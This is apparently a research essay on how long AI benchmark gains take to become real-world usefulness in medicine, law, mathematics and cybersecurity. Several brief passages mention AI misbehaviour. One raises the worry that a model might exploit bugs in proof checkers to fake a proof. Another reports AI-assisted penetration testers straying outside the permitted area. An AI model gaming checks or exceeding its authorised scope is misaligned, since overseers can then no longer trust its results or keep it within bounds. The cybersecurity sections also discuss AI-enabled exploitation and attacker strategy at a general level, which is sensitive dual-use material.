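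Users of the tool in Nairobi didn't have to decide what to ask, which was the step at which Bean's participants failed. But good design doesn't guarantee success. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a widely used American program, older than today's language models, that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in use it missed 67% of cases while raising alarms for 18% of all patients.

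### How long the lags lasted

GPT-4's examination results in March 2023 are a natural starting point for both professions.

| Who, and at what | Best evidence | Lag from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Law students, working faster | Choi and colleagues, summer 2023 | 5 months at most |
| Law students, producing better work on most assignments | Schwarcz and colleagues, working paper of March 2025 | 24 months at most |
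| Practising lawyers | No large trial to date it by | Unknown |
| Doctors, planning treatment on paper | Goh and colleagues, finished by April 2024 | 13 months at most |
| Clinicians, treating patients with fewer errors | Korom and colleagues, early 2025 | About 2 years at most |
| The public, judging symptoms | Bean and colleagues, autumn 2024 | Censored: more than 17 months |

For beginners, law looks much like software. AI saved law students time almost as soon as models scored well, as it had for junior developers on simple tasks. In software, the lag of about a year applied to experts working on their own projects. The legal trials did not test the equivalent group, such as partners who have advised the same company for ten years. Such a partner may gain less than a student, because the model lacks background on the client, or more, because the partner can quickly spot a bad argument.

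As in biology, the lag also depends on the benchmark it is measured from. If a strong result in law means producing a client's finished documents without a mistake, AI has not achieved one yet.

In medicine, the lag can depend more on the person using the model than on the model itself. Bean's participants gained nothing from the model's advice, even though no licensing rule or hospital committee restricted their access to it. A few months later, trained clinicians in Nairobi made fewer mistakes with a model from the same company. Companies could shorten the lag for the public by building models that ask patients better questions, even if those models scored no higher on a medical examination.

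## Mathematics: from test problems to research results

If high benchmark scores can quickly lead to useful work in any field, they should in mathematics, where nearly every proposed cause of the lag is weak. A mathematician needs no laboratory, licence or client's permission, and can usually write a problem down in full, so a model misses little context. Computers can also check some proofs completely.

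### Scores from 2024 to 2026

By late 2024 the older mathematics benchmarks could barely distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians wrote a harder one, FrontierMath, with 300 unpublished problems in three tiers of difficulty. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, thought the hardest tier might remain unsolved by AI for several years, according to a Chinese news article by henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

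In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students (djbinder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Olympiad answers are written proofs. Greg Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that two judges score each proof with a detailed rubric, which they revise when a proof uses an unexpected argument.

In the same month Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. Most of the writers were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who did a few weeks of research and condensed it into one question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model answers with a short program that returns a number, formula or similar object. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model can get a problem right by spotting a numerical pattern it can't prove.

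The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro later that year, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2% in mid-2026. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which would be 40 of the 41 problems Epoch keeps private. Astra also solved the only remaining problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. That problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

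Part of the rise came from repairs to the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19%, or about nine problems. Even if none of the 19 faulty problems could be solved as written, it would have solved only about 30% of the sound ones, so the repairs can't explain most of the rise to 90%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. That access probably doesn't explain GPT-5 Pro's score, because five of the eight problems the model solved in two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. Elicitation made a large difference on the earlier tiers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported over 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch measured 11% with its own tools.

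### Open problems from May 2026

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), a language model first settled a fairly famous open problem in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, one of hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

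| Date | Tests | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold, about 5% on Tier 4 | No famous problem settled yet |
| Late 2025 | 19% on Tier 4 | No famous problem settled yet |
| May 2026 | Epoch finds many errors in FrontierMath | Unit distance conjecture disproved |
| June and July 2026 | 90.2% on Tier 4 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions |
| September 2026 | 97.6% on Tier 4 | Navier–Stokes problem solved |
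| October 2026 | Tier 4 already saturated | OpenAI releases hundreds of results |
| November 2026 | Tier 4 already saturated | Riemann hypothesis proved |

As late as August, AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come on Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes mathematicians asking what made those problems unusual. AI's results over the next three months came from other parts of mathematics, so the Erdős problems can't have been a special case.

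The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes how OpenAI's September 8 announcement of a solution started a debate about credit. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao, 2026) traces their work to earlier research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

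In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, for which they used AI heavily. A computer finds an approximate flow that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) notes that this was one of the routes mathematicians expected to work. The general plan therefore came from humans, and much of AI's help must have been in carrying it out.

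### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes below any given size stays about as close as possible to the value given by a known formula. In August 2026 a research version of Claude made progress on a related question about primes, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution.

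Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account of who did what in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had already proved a version for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at the same point. For example, (x − 2)³ vanishes three times at x = 2, and one can detect this by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so Stepanov's argument doesn't carry over directly.

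Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and picked the part of number theory where they might work again. By Alpöge's account, Claude did far more than Alpöge near the end. They needed a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, with each link standing in for multiplicity. Claude proposed that a sum of length X needs √X links, or 1,000 links for a sum of length one million. The timeline in Alpöge's letter runs from a related OpenAI result on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16.

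This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. But an employee trying to flatter the product would not have needed to describe the human guidance in such detail, and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's account of it.

### A day to check, and years to understand

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long. An attempt at a written version came to over 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

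The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people compiled the code. They also had to check that it proved the right statement, since a library could redefine a term, by mistake or on purpose, and then prove something trivial. People had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library, described in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, so nobody had to trust Claude's translation. Several independent checkers then accepted every step. Two of them have been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics.

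That day of checking relied on a lot of earlier work. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that in 2026 powerful models became good at finding bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Volunteers and developers responded with more checkers, 36 by December. Breitner had just finished one of the two checkers proven correct when Alpöge announced the result.

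Checking is harder when people have to match a formal proof with a written one. In a paper summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem can still be true, but the Lean check doesn't verify the argument that mathematicians would read. Formal checking also takes time. When Buckmaster announced three results in September, a fourth had to wait because its Lean check was unfinished (Computational Complexity, 2026).

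Nobody yet understands most of the Riemann proof. Mathematicians value a proof partly for its ideas, so the physicist's or engineer's attitude that a certified answer is enough doesn't suit their field. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between areas. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the proof's ideas to take years.

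### Success rates behind the headlines

The announcements give little idea of what happens when mathematicians ask a model about their own problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom note that announcements usually leave out details such as the number of failed attempts, the cost, and how much mathematicians steered the model. To fill this gap, they gave five models the same 68 open Erdős problems to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

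Bloom chose the 68 problems from 652 open ones because they were interesting and difficult, so models might do better on the rest. Astra succeeded on only two, so its true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

OpenAI's October release suggests a similar rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372, though other counts of the release run as high as 706. OpenAI said it had completely solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. The complete solutions amount to about 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

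A model that solves 6% of major open problems will most likely produce nothing usable for a mathematician who has spent ten years on one of them, even though a company that tries 4,000 can publish many successes. But ordinary research includes many smaller questions, such as whether a lemma holds or whether somebody has already proved it, and the model probably answers many more of those. None of these results measures how many it answers or how much time the answers save, because no one compared mathematicians working with and without AI.

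Alpöge's success also came from guiding Claude over months of work. Torres cites Quanta's comparison of this approach with OpenAI's release, in which most results came from a single prompt. An expert who can redirect a model when it goes wrong may get much more from it than the 6% suggests. However, Alpöge used an internal Anthropic model that most mathematicians don't have.

### Testing whether cheap checking shortens the lag

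A success rate of 6% can be useful if checking is quick. As in other fields, AI saves time only if its chance of success is greater than the time spent on prompting and review divided by the time the job takes by hand. Suppose a proof would take a mathematician 1,000 hours and prompting takes 10. If a person has to referee every attempt for 100 hours, the threshold is 11%, and using a model that succeeds 6% of the time wastes effort. If Lean rejects the failures and the mathematician spends an hour confirming the formal statement, the threshold falls to about 1%.

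The October release fits this explanation only partly. Only 42% of its results came with a complete Lean proof, so people still have to referee hundreds of pages of the models' mathematics. Counterexamples, which are often easier to check than a general proof, made up 21% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Torres, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted in mid-November that people had still not run the standard tests on many of the results.

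Comparing mathematics with biology or law can't isolate the effect of easy checking, because mathematics has other advantages. It involves no experiments, few clients and little missing context, and AI companies have put great effort into it. Comparing different parts of a mathematician's job is a better test, since they share most of these other advantages.

Choosing problems has no automatic check. For the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch collects unsolved problems that mathematicians care about and whose solutions a program can verify. Burnham said on the podcast in May 2026 that AI systems were not very good at finding suitable problems, but admitted that the requirements were somewhat unnatural. Epoch picks problems that are likely to need new ideas. In August, Epoch's impression from mathematicians was that AI's insights so far were of a kind people regularly have. The Riemann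 proof may change that view once people understand it.

There is no automatic check for explanations either, and they lag behind proofs. Tao ranked three results announced on November 20 by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was readable, but three mathematicians had written it with AI. The Navier–Stokes paper was technically readable but still needed to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof existed only as code.

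Refereeing is harder to fit into the pattern. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it, hours after Alpöge's announcement. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Some of the reported problems may be false alarms, and Conrad may have known of the same ones. Still, AI seems to help with refereeing although no program can check a draft like this. This is probably because a reader can judge a reported gap by turning to the page and checking that one step, so easy checking may matter here too.

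The comparison therefore supports the explanation, though the evidence on problem choice and refereeing is only a remark and an anecdote. The comparison also suggests that easy checking shortens the lag only for the work that the check covers. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and that mathematicians should also give academic credit for good explanations. In that sense an open problem is also a benchmark, and solving one doesn't guarantee that mathematicians learn much from the solution.

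On September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer itself has little direct use, because engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well without it. If Tao is right, AI could settle a field's main question and leave the people who work in it worse off.

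### Before, alongside or after saturation

The table below gives the lag from each of three test results to each of three research results. Negative numbers mean the research result came first.

| Strong test result | Unit distance conjecture (May 2026) | Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold (July 2025) | 10 months | 14 months | 16 months |
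| 90% on Tier 4 (June 2026) | −1 month | 3 months | 5 months |
| Saturation of Tier 4 (September 2026) | −4 months | Less than −1 month | 2 months |

The first research results in mathematics came before models saturated the hardest test, and others came at about the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 98% score (rounded up) and says that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. In software, by contrast, models scored above 50% on SWE-bench Verified months before they probably began to help experienced developers.

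The negative lags need some caution because AI companies use their internal models on research before releasing them, while outsiders publish scores only for models they can test. An unreleased model might have scored 90% on Tier 4 well before June. The order in the table could reflect when scores became public rather than when models became able to do the work.

The end point is also lenient, since a single success by a company or its employees is enough to meet it. A stricter end point, such as measured time savings for mathematicians in general, would make the lag longer by an unknown amount. The results show that by late 2026 AI could greatly help at least one expert at the centre of the field, Alpöge. The software trials found the opposite for experts in early 2025, though with much weaker models.

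Experts overestimated AI in METR's first software trial but underestimated it in mathematics. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI or people would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

Adding the software lag of about a year to the date of the olympiad result would have predicted the first famous result for July 2026, two months after it happened. Counting from the saturation of Tier 4 would have predicted September 2027, 16 months late. The lag from software can work well in a new field, but only if the forecaster also picks the right test to count from.

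## Cybersecurity: when dangerous capability reached practice

Cybersecurity shares most of the advantages of mathematics, including results that are easy to check. The same skills serve defenders and attackers, so we can observe helpful and harmful use side by side. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program, turn it into a working way to misuse the program, and then do damage with it. AI may help find flaws long before anyone suffers damage, so we need to measure the lag for each step separately.

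### From puzzles to simulated attacks

Cybench, a 2024 benchmark, has 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each task, a model has to break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Scores rose faster than forecasters expected. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench by April 2026, along with CyberGym, a newer benchmark built on 1,507 real past flaws.

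The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models on its own tasks since 2023, and its results are easier to date. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the institute, also describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
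|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, expert tasks | No model completed any before April 2025 | 73% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| CyberGym | 74% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Essentially saturated (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 16 of 32 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22 of 32 (Mythos Preview), with 3 of 10 attempts finished |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | 0% (Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025) | 29.2% (Mythos Preview), then 36.7% (Mythos 5, June 2026) |

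Researchers have also measured time horizons for hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models of early 2026 completed half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 8 months as estimated in November 2025 and 4.7 months as estimated in February 2026, and two later models beat the faster trend. If real attacks required a time horizon eight times longer than the tests do, models would need three more doublings, which would take 24 months at the slower pace and about 14 at the faster.

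The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because nobody defends them and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and its release caused no catastrophe.

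Epoch AI's review in June found a large advance in exploiting flaws. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, and others on benchmarks too close to saturation to show the difference.

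The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in an average month of 2025. But Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. Older models might also have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

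Epoch AI thinks the practical gain came mostly from people spending less time checking false alarms, because a model that exploits a suspected flaw shows that the flaw is real. If so, AI was already useful for finding flaws before April 2026, and the change can't be dated to the release of any single model.

### Trials of people with and without AI

The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AI made no clear difference to how many people completed any of the three simulated attacks, and almost nobody completed the harder ones.

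On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions, so AI may have mainly helped them get started and stay motivated. These differences could be due to chance. Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

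The same team repeated the challenges in April 2026 without human participants. The coding agent Claude Code, running publicly available models, solved each challenge in under an hour (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The whole set cost less than $20, and the prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge.

The human participants had used models from August 2025 or earlier, so at most eight months later nearly anyone could complete tasks that people had failed with AI help. Better models probably explain only part of the change. A chatbot gives advice that a person has to carry out, while an agent runs the commands, reads the errors and tries again. The 2025 models might have done much better as agents, in which case part of the lag was due to elicitation.

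A later experiment found gains among people with more skill. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. They paired 40 participants by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Everyone had eight hours to examine the same network.

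| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested something outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the best individual score came from someone without it. The agent alone never got past the outer part of the network, but a benchmark that only added up points would have rated it above the average person with AI.

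Practitioners gained this much from a model that scores about half as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on ExpertCrowd-SWE's hard software tasks. AI may therefore become useful in security work at a lower level of capability, perhaps because testers can try an idea and immediately see whether it works.

Results from a hacking competition suggest that experts gain more from AI agents than novices do. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without them, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. According to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, some weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower because their agents got stuck and nobody redirected them. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the best AI teams may have been stronger to begin with. RAND's results suggest larger gains for novices,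 but they come from tests of chatbots and mostly from one easy task.

### The PHP flaws

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, after an outside audit, but nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and the team couldn't agree on a fix.

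The security company Calif began a new audit using AI on July 30, 2026. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a working exploit, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. An engineer who had worked on the 2024 audit writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that the code had not changed since then but had become much cheaper to examine. Tolmo sells AI security tools, so it has an interest in that explanation. The dates do fit Epoch's finding that AI had advanced most at exploiting flaws, since people had already found this flaw.

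AI also gave the PHP team more reports to check. From July to mid-October, the team disclosed 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision.

The fix was released 71 days after Calif's report. Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before that release (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). They may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Either way, defenders had a head start of about two months.

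Attackers then did some damage, but less than many people had feared. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that one security company had counted at least six successful break-ins by October 29. Another company, Dream, found 24 compromised firewalls and traced the attack to a Chinese group that went on to target servers linked to the US government. The group had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes signs of AI agents in a separate breach of a European government body. These reports don't establish how much the AI contributed, since skilled attackers might have succeeded without it.

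*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) gives two reasons why no wave of mass attacks followed. The largest hosting companies had received the fixes early and mostly kept them secret, and the flaws were hard to exploit. Many servers still lacked the fixes at the end of October, so more damage could have followed.

### The cryptography warning

The lag for the latest discovery can't be measured. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The models also have no public benchmark scores, because nobody outside the companies has tested them.

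As far as anyone can tell, defenders again knew about the weaknesses first. Both companies had been several years away from switching to newer, unaffected standards, but now plan to switch in the first half of 2027. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer than updating PHP, though, and other laboratories may find the same weaknesses before everyone has switched.

### How long each lag lasted

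April 2026, when Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert tasks, is a reasonable starting point.

| End point | Best evidence | Lag from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find many more flaws | Records of 21 organisations, April and May 2026 | None, and perhaps negative |
| People without expertise can complete simulated attacks | Sperisen and colleagues, April 2026 | None |
| Outside researchers exploit a critical flaw in widely used software | PHP, August 2026 | 4 months at most |
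| Penetration testers find more with AI | Yu and colleagues, November 2026 | 7 months at most |
| Attackers with AI tools break into government systems | PHP, October 2026 | 6 months at most |
| Attackers do mass damage with AI | Not seen by the end of October 2026 | Censored: more than 6 months |

If we counted from April 2025, when a model first completed any expert task, the lag in every row would be a year longer. The lag for harmful use could also be negative, since Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI companies had already found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in their operations. AI may at first have helped them with simple parts of the work, as coding assistants did for programmers in 2024.

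The last row is weak evidence of what AI can do, because damage also depends on defenders. If the PHP flaws had leaked in August instead of October, the same exploit could have caused far more harm. A forecaster would be wrong to treat the lack of mass damage as evidence of weak models.

### How attackers differ from practitioners

An attacker can benefit from a success rate that would be useless to a software developer. Dream's attackers narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to a list of 240 and got into 24, or one in ten. They seem to have lost little from the 216 failed attempts, and two of the 24 led to the government-linked servers they wanted.

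Attackers also don't need well-written code, since no maintainer reviews an exploit for style. They don't have to respect limits either. A professional who lets an agent stray into somebody else's network may lose the client, while a criminal may benefit from having another victim. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people intervened 1,131 times to direct the AI, and 21.5% of these interventions restricted or stopped what it was doing.

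Repeated attempts help less if each failure can alert the defenders. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure the defenders notice and shut the attacker out with probability d. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of eventual success is:

P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

An attacker who has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and is never detected will eventually succeed. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of being detected, and detection ends the attack, the overall chance of success falls to 53%. If the chance of detection is 50%, it falls to 18%. Benchmarks without defenders in effect set the chance of detection to zero, so their scores are a much better guide to attacks on neglected systems than on well-guarded ones. Spies, who want to stay hidden for months, also need more reliable tools than criminals who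 attack thousands of targets at once. One of the firewalls in Dream's report crashed during the attack and never came back online.

Some attackers also lack expertise, which in 2025 kept most novices from completing RAND's challenges even with AI. The April test showed that attackers now need much less expertise to use agents against easy targets. But the agent in Yu's experiment got no further than the outer network without a person to redirect it, so an unskilled attacker using an agent may do little better than the agent alone.

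Poor feedback also handicaps attackers. They usually know when they have got in, but often can't see why an attempt failed, whereas defenders have the source code and the logs. The handicap is smaller for software such as PHP, which anyone can install and practise on.

Finally, attackers may have to wait for access to the strongest models. Companies can restrict these models or train them to refuse to help attackers, but this stops working once somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in cyber skills, and that the gap has since narrowed. Restricting a model may therefore give defenders several months, which was long enough to fix PHP but is probably too short to replace the internet's cryptography.

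The lag is probably shorter for skilled attackers than for ordinary practitioners when the targets are numerous and poorly defended, and longer for unskilled attackers facing an active defence. No trial has yet measured either group against active defenders, so this judgment relies more on argument than on data.

### Which points carry over to biology

People who want to cause harm with biology can also ignore professional rules, but they too may lack expertise. Expertise mattered in both the laboratory trials and RAND's. Old trials may be unreliable guides, because in RAND's retest an agent solved within months what people with chatbots could not. The same could happen with the parts of biology that people do on a screen, such as planning and choosing materials.

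Retrying is harder in biology than in cybersecurity because a failed experiment takes days and uses up materials, and the person may not learn what went wrong. An AI agent can't do the physical work for a novice who lacks access to an automated laboratory. An attacker also can't repeat one success against thousands of targets at almost no cost, as they could with a software exploit. These differences suggest a longer lag in biology than in cybersecurity.

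Being wrong about biology would have worse consequences, though. Security companies see thousands of small attacks and can notice when attackers start to use AI, but biology has no similar source of early warnings. Defenders also fixed PHP in ten weeks with a software update, which isn't possible for human bodies. AI hasn't yet caused mass damage in cybersecurity, but defenders there can often move first, so this is weak evidence that it won't cause mass damage in biology.

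## Forecasting one field from another

The simplest way to apply the software lag to another field is to take the date of a strong benchmark result there, add about a year, and expect AI to be useful by that later date. In biology, o3 outscored the virologists in April 2025, so the forecast is that AI will be useful there by about April 2026.

The forecast depends on four premises:

1. In software, AI became useful about a year after strong benchmark scores.
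2. The other field has a comparable benchmark result with a known date.
3. Whatever delayed usefulness in software causes about the same delay in the other field.
4. Models keep improving at about the same pace.

The claim about software holds up fairly well for experienced developers, give or take six months. Finding a comparable benchmark result in other fields is harder. If the virology test counts, the lag in biology began in April 2025, but if the model must plan a complete cloning experiment, it hasn't begun yet. The weakest premise is that delays in other fields have the same causes as in software, since biologists still have to wait for cells to grow even when a model plans the experiment.

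### Shumer's essay and its critics

Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools, published the most popular version of this argument in February 2026. It had more than 55 million views within a day. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) describes telling an AI what app to build, leaving for four hours and coming back to finished work. Shumer argues that lawyers, doctors and accountants will soon have the same experience because AI gets better at all mental work at once, and quotes AI developers' estimates of one to five years. In the longer original, Shumer also wrote that gains in coding sometimes reach other fields about a year later, according to Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*.

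Shumer's one-year lag is between usefulness in software and usefulness in other fields, not between a benchmark score and usefulness. Whether it fits the evidence depends on which software developers we consider. Junior developers gained from AI in 2022 and law students in summer 2023, about a year later, as Shumer would predict. But experienced developers working on their own projects probably didn't start saving time until the second half of 2025 or early 2026, at least two years after the law students.

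Shumer also predicted that if AI "kind of works" for a task, it will almost certainly do that task nearly perfectly six months later. Nine months after the prediction, models had improved quickly, but the best one on Harvey's legal benchmark still made at least one mistake in nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, replied that "there are no compilers for law". A compiler rejects badly broken code at once, and AI companies can use such automatic checks to train their models, but nobody has an equivalent check for a treatment plan or a marketing campaign. This may well explain why finished legal work has lagged behind code, but not why GPT-4 so soon saved time for law students, who could read a draft and fix it themselves. Kahn's argument is mainly about full automation, which needs reliable checks far more than uplift does.

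Kahn also points out that human experts agreed with each other on only 71% of GDPval comparisons, and that the automated grader agreed with them on 66%. Kahn infers that an automated check of professional work might be wrong a third of the time, but that goes too far, because two experts can disagree about which of two good reports is better. By this measure, the automated grader was only five percentage points worse than another expert.

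The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype". In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he objects that METR's time horizons require only 50% reliability and cover only coding. Both objections matter for a forecast, but the first mostly delays the predicted date by 14 to 18 months, the time models take to improve from 50% to 80% reliability.

Marcus also cites METR's trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI but thought they were faster. That is a good reason to distrust Shumer's impressions, and those of a law firm's managing partner whom Shumer cites. It is much weaker evidence about the models of February 2026, because the trial used models that were about a year old by then. Marcus agrees that the newest coding systems had recently become better at working unsupervised.

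The two sides disagree less about dates than their tone suggests. Kahn still expects AI to transform office work by 2029, which is within Shumer's range of one to five years.

### How many cases there really are

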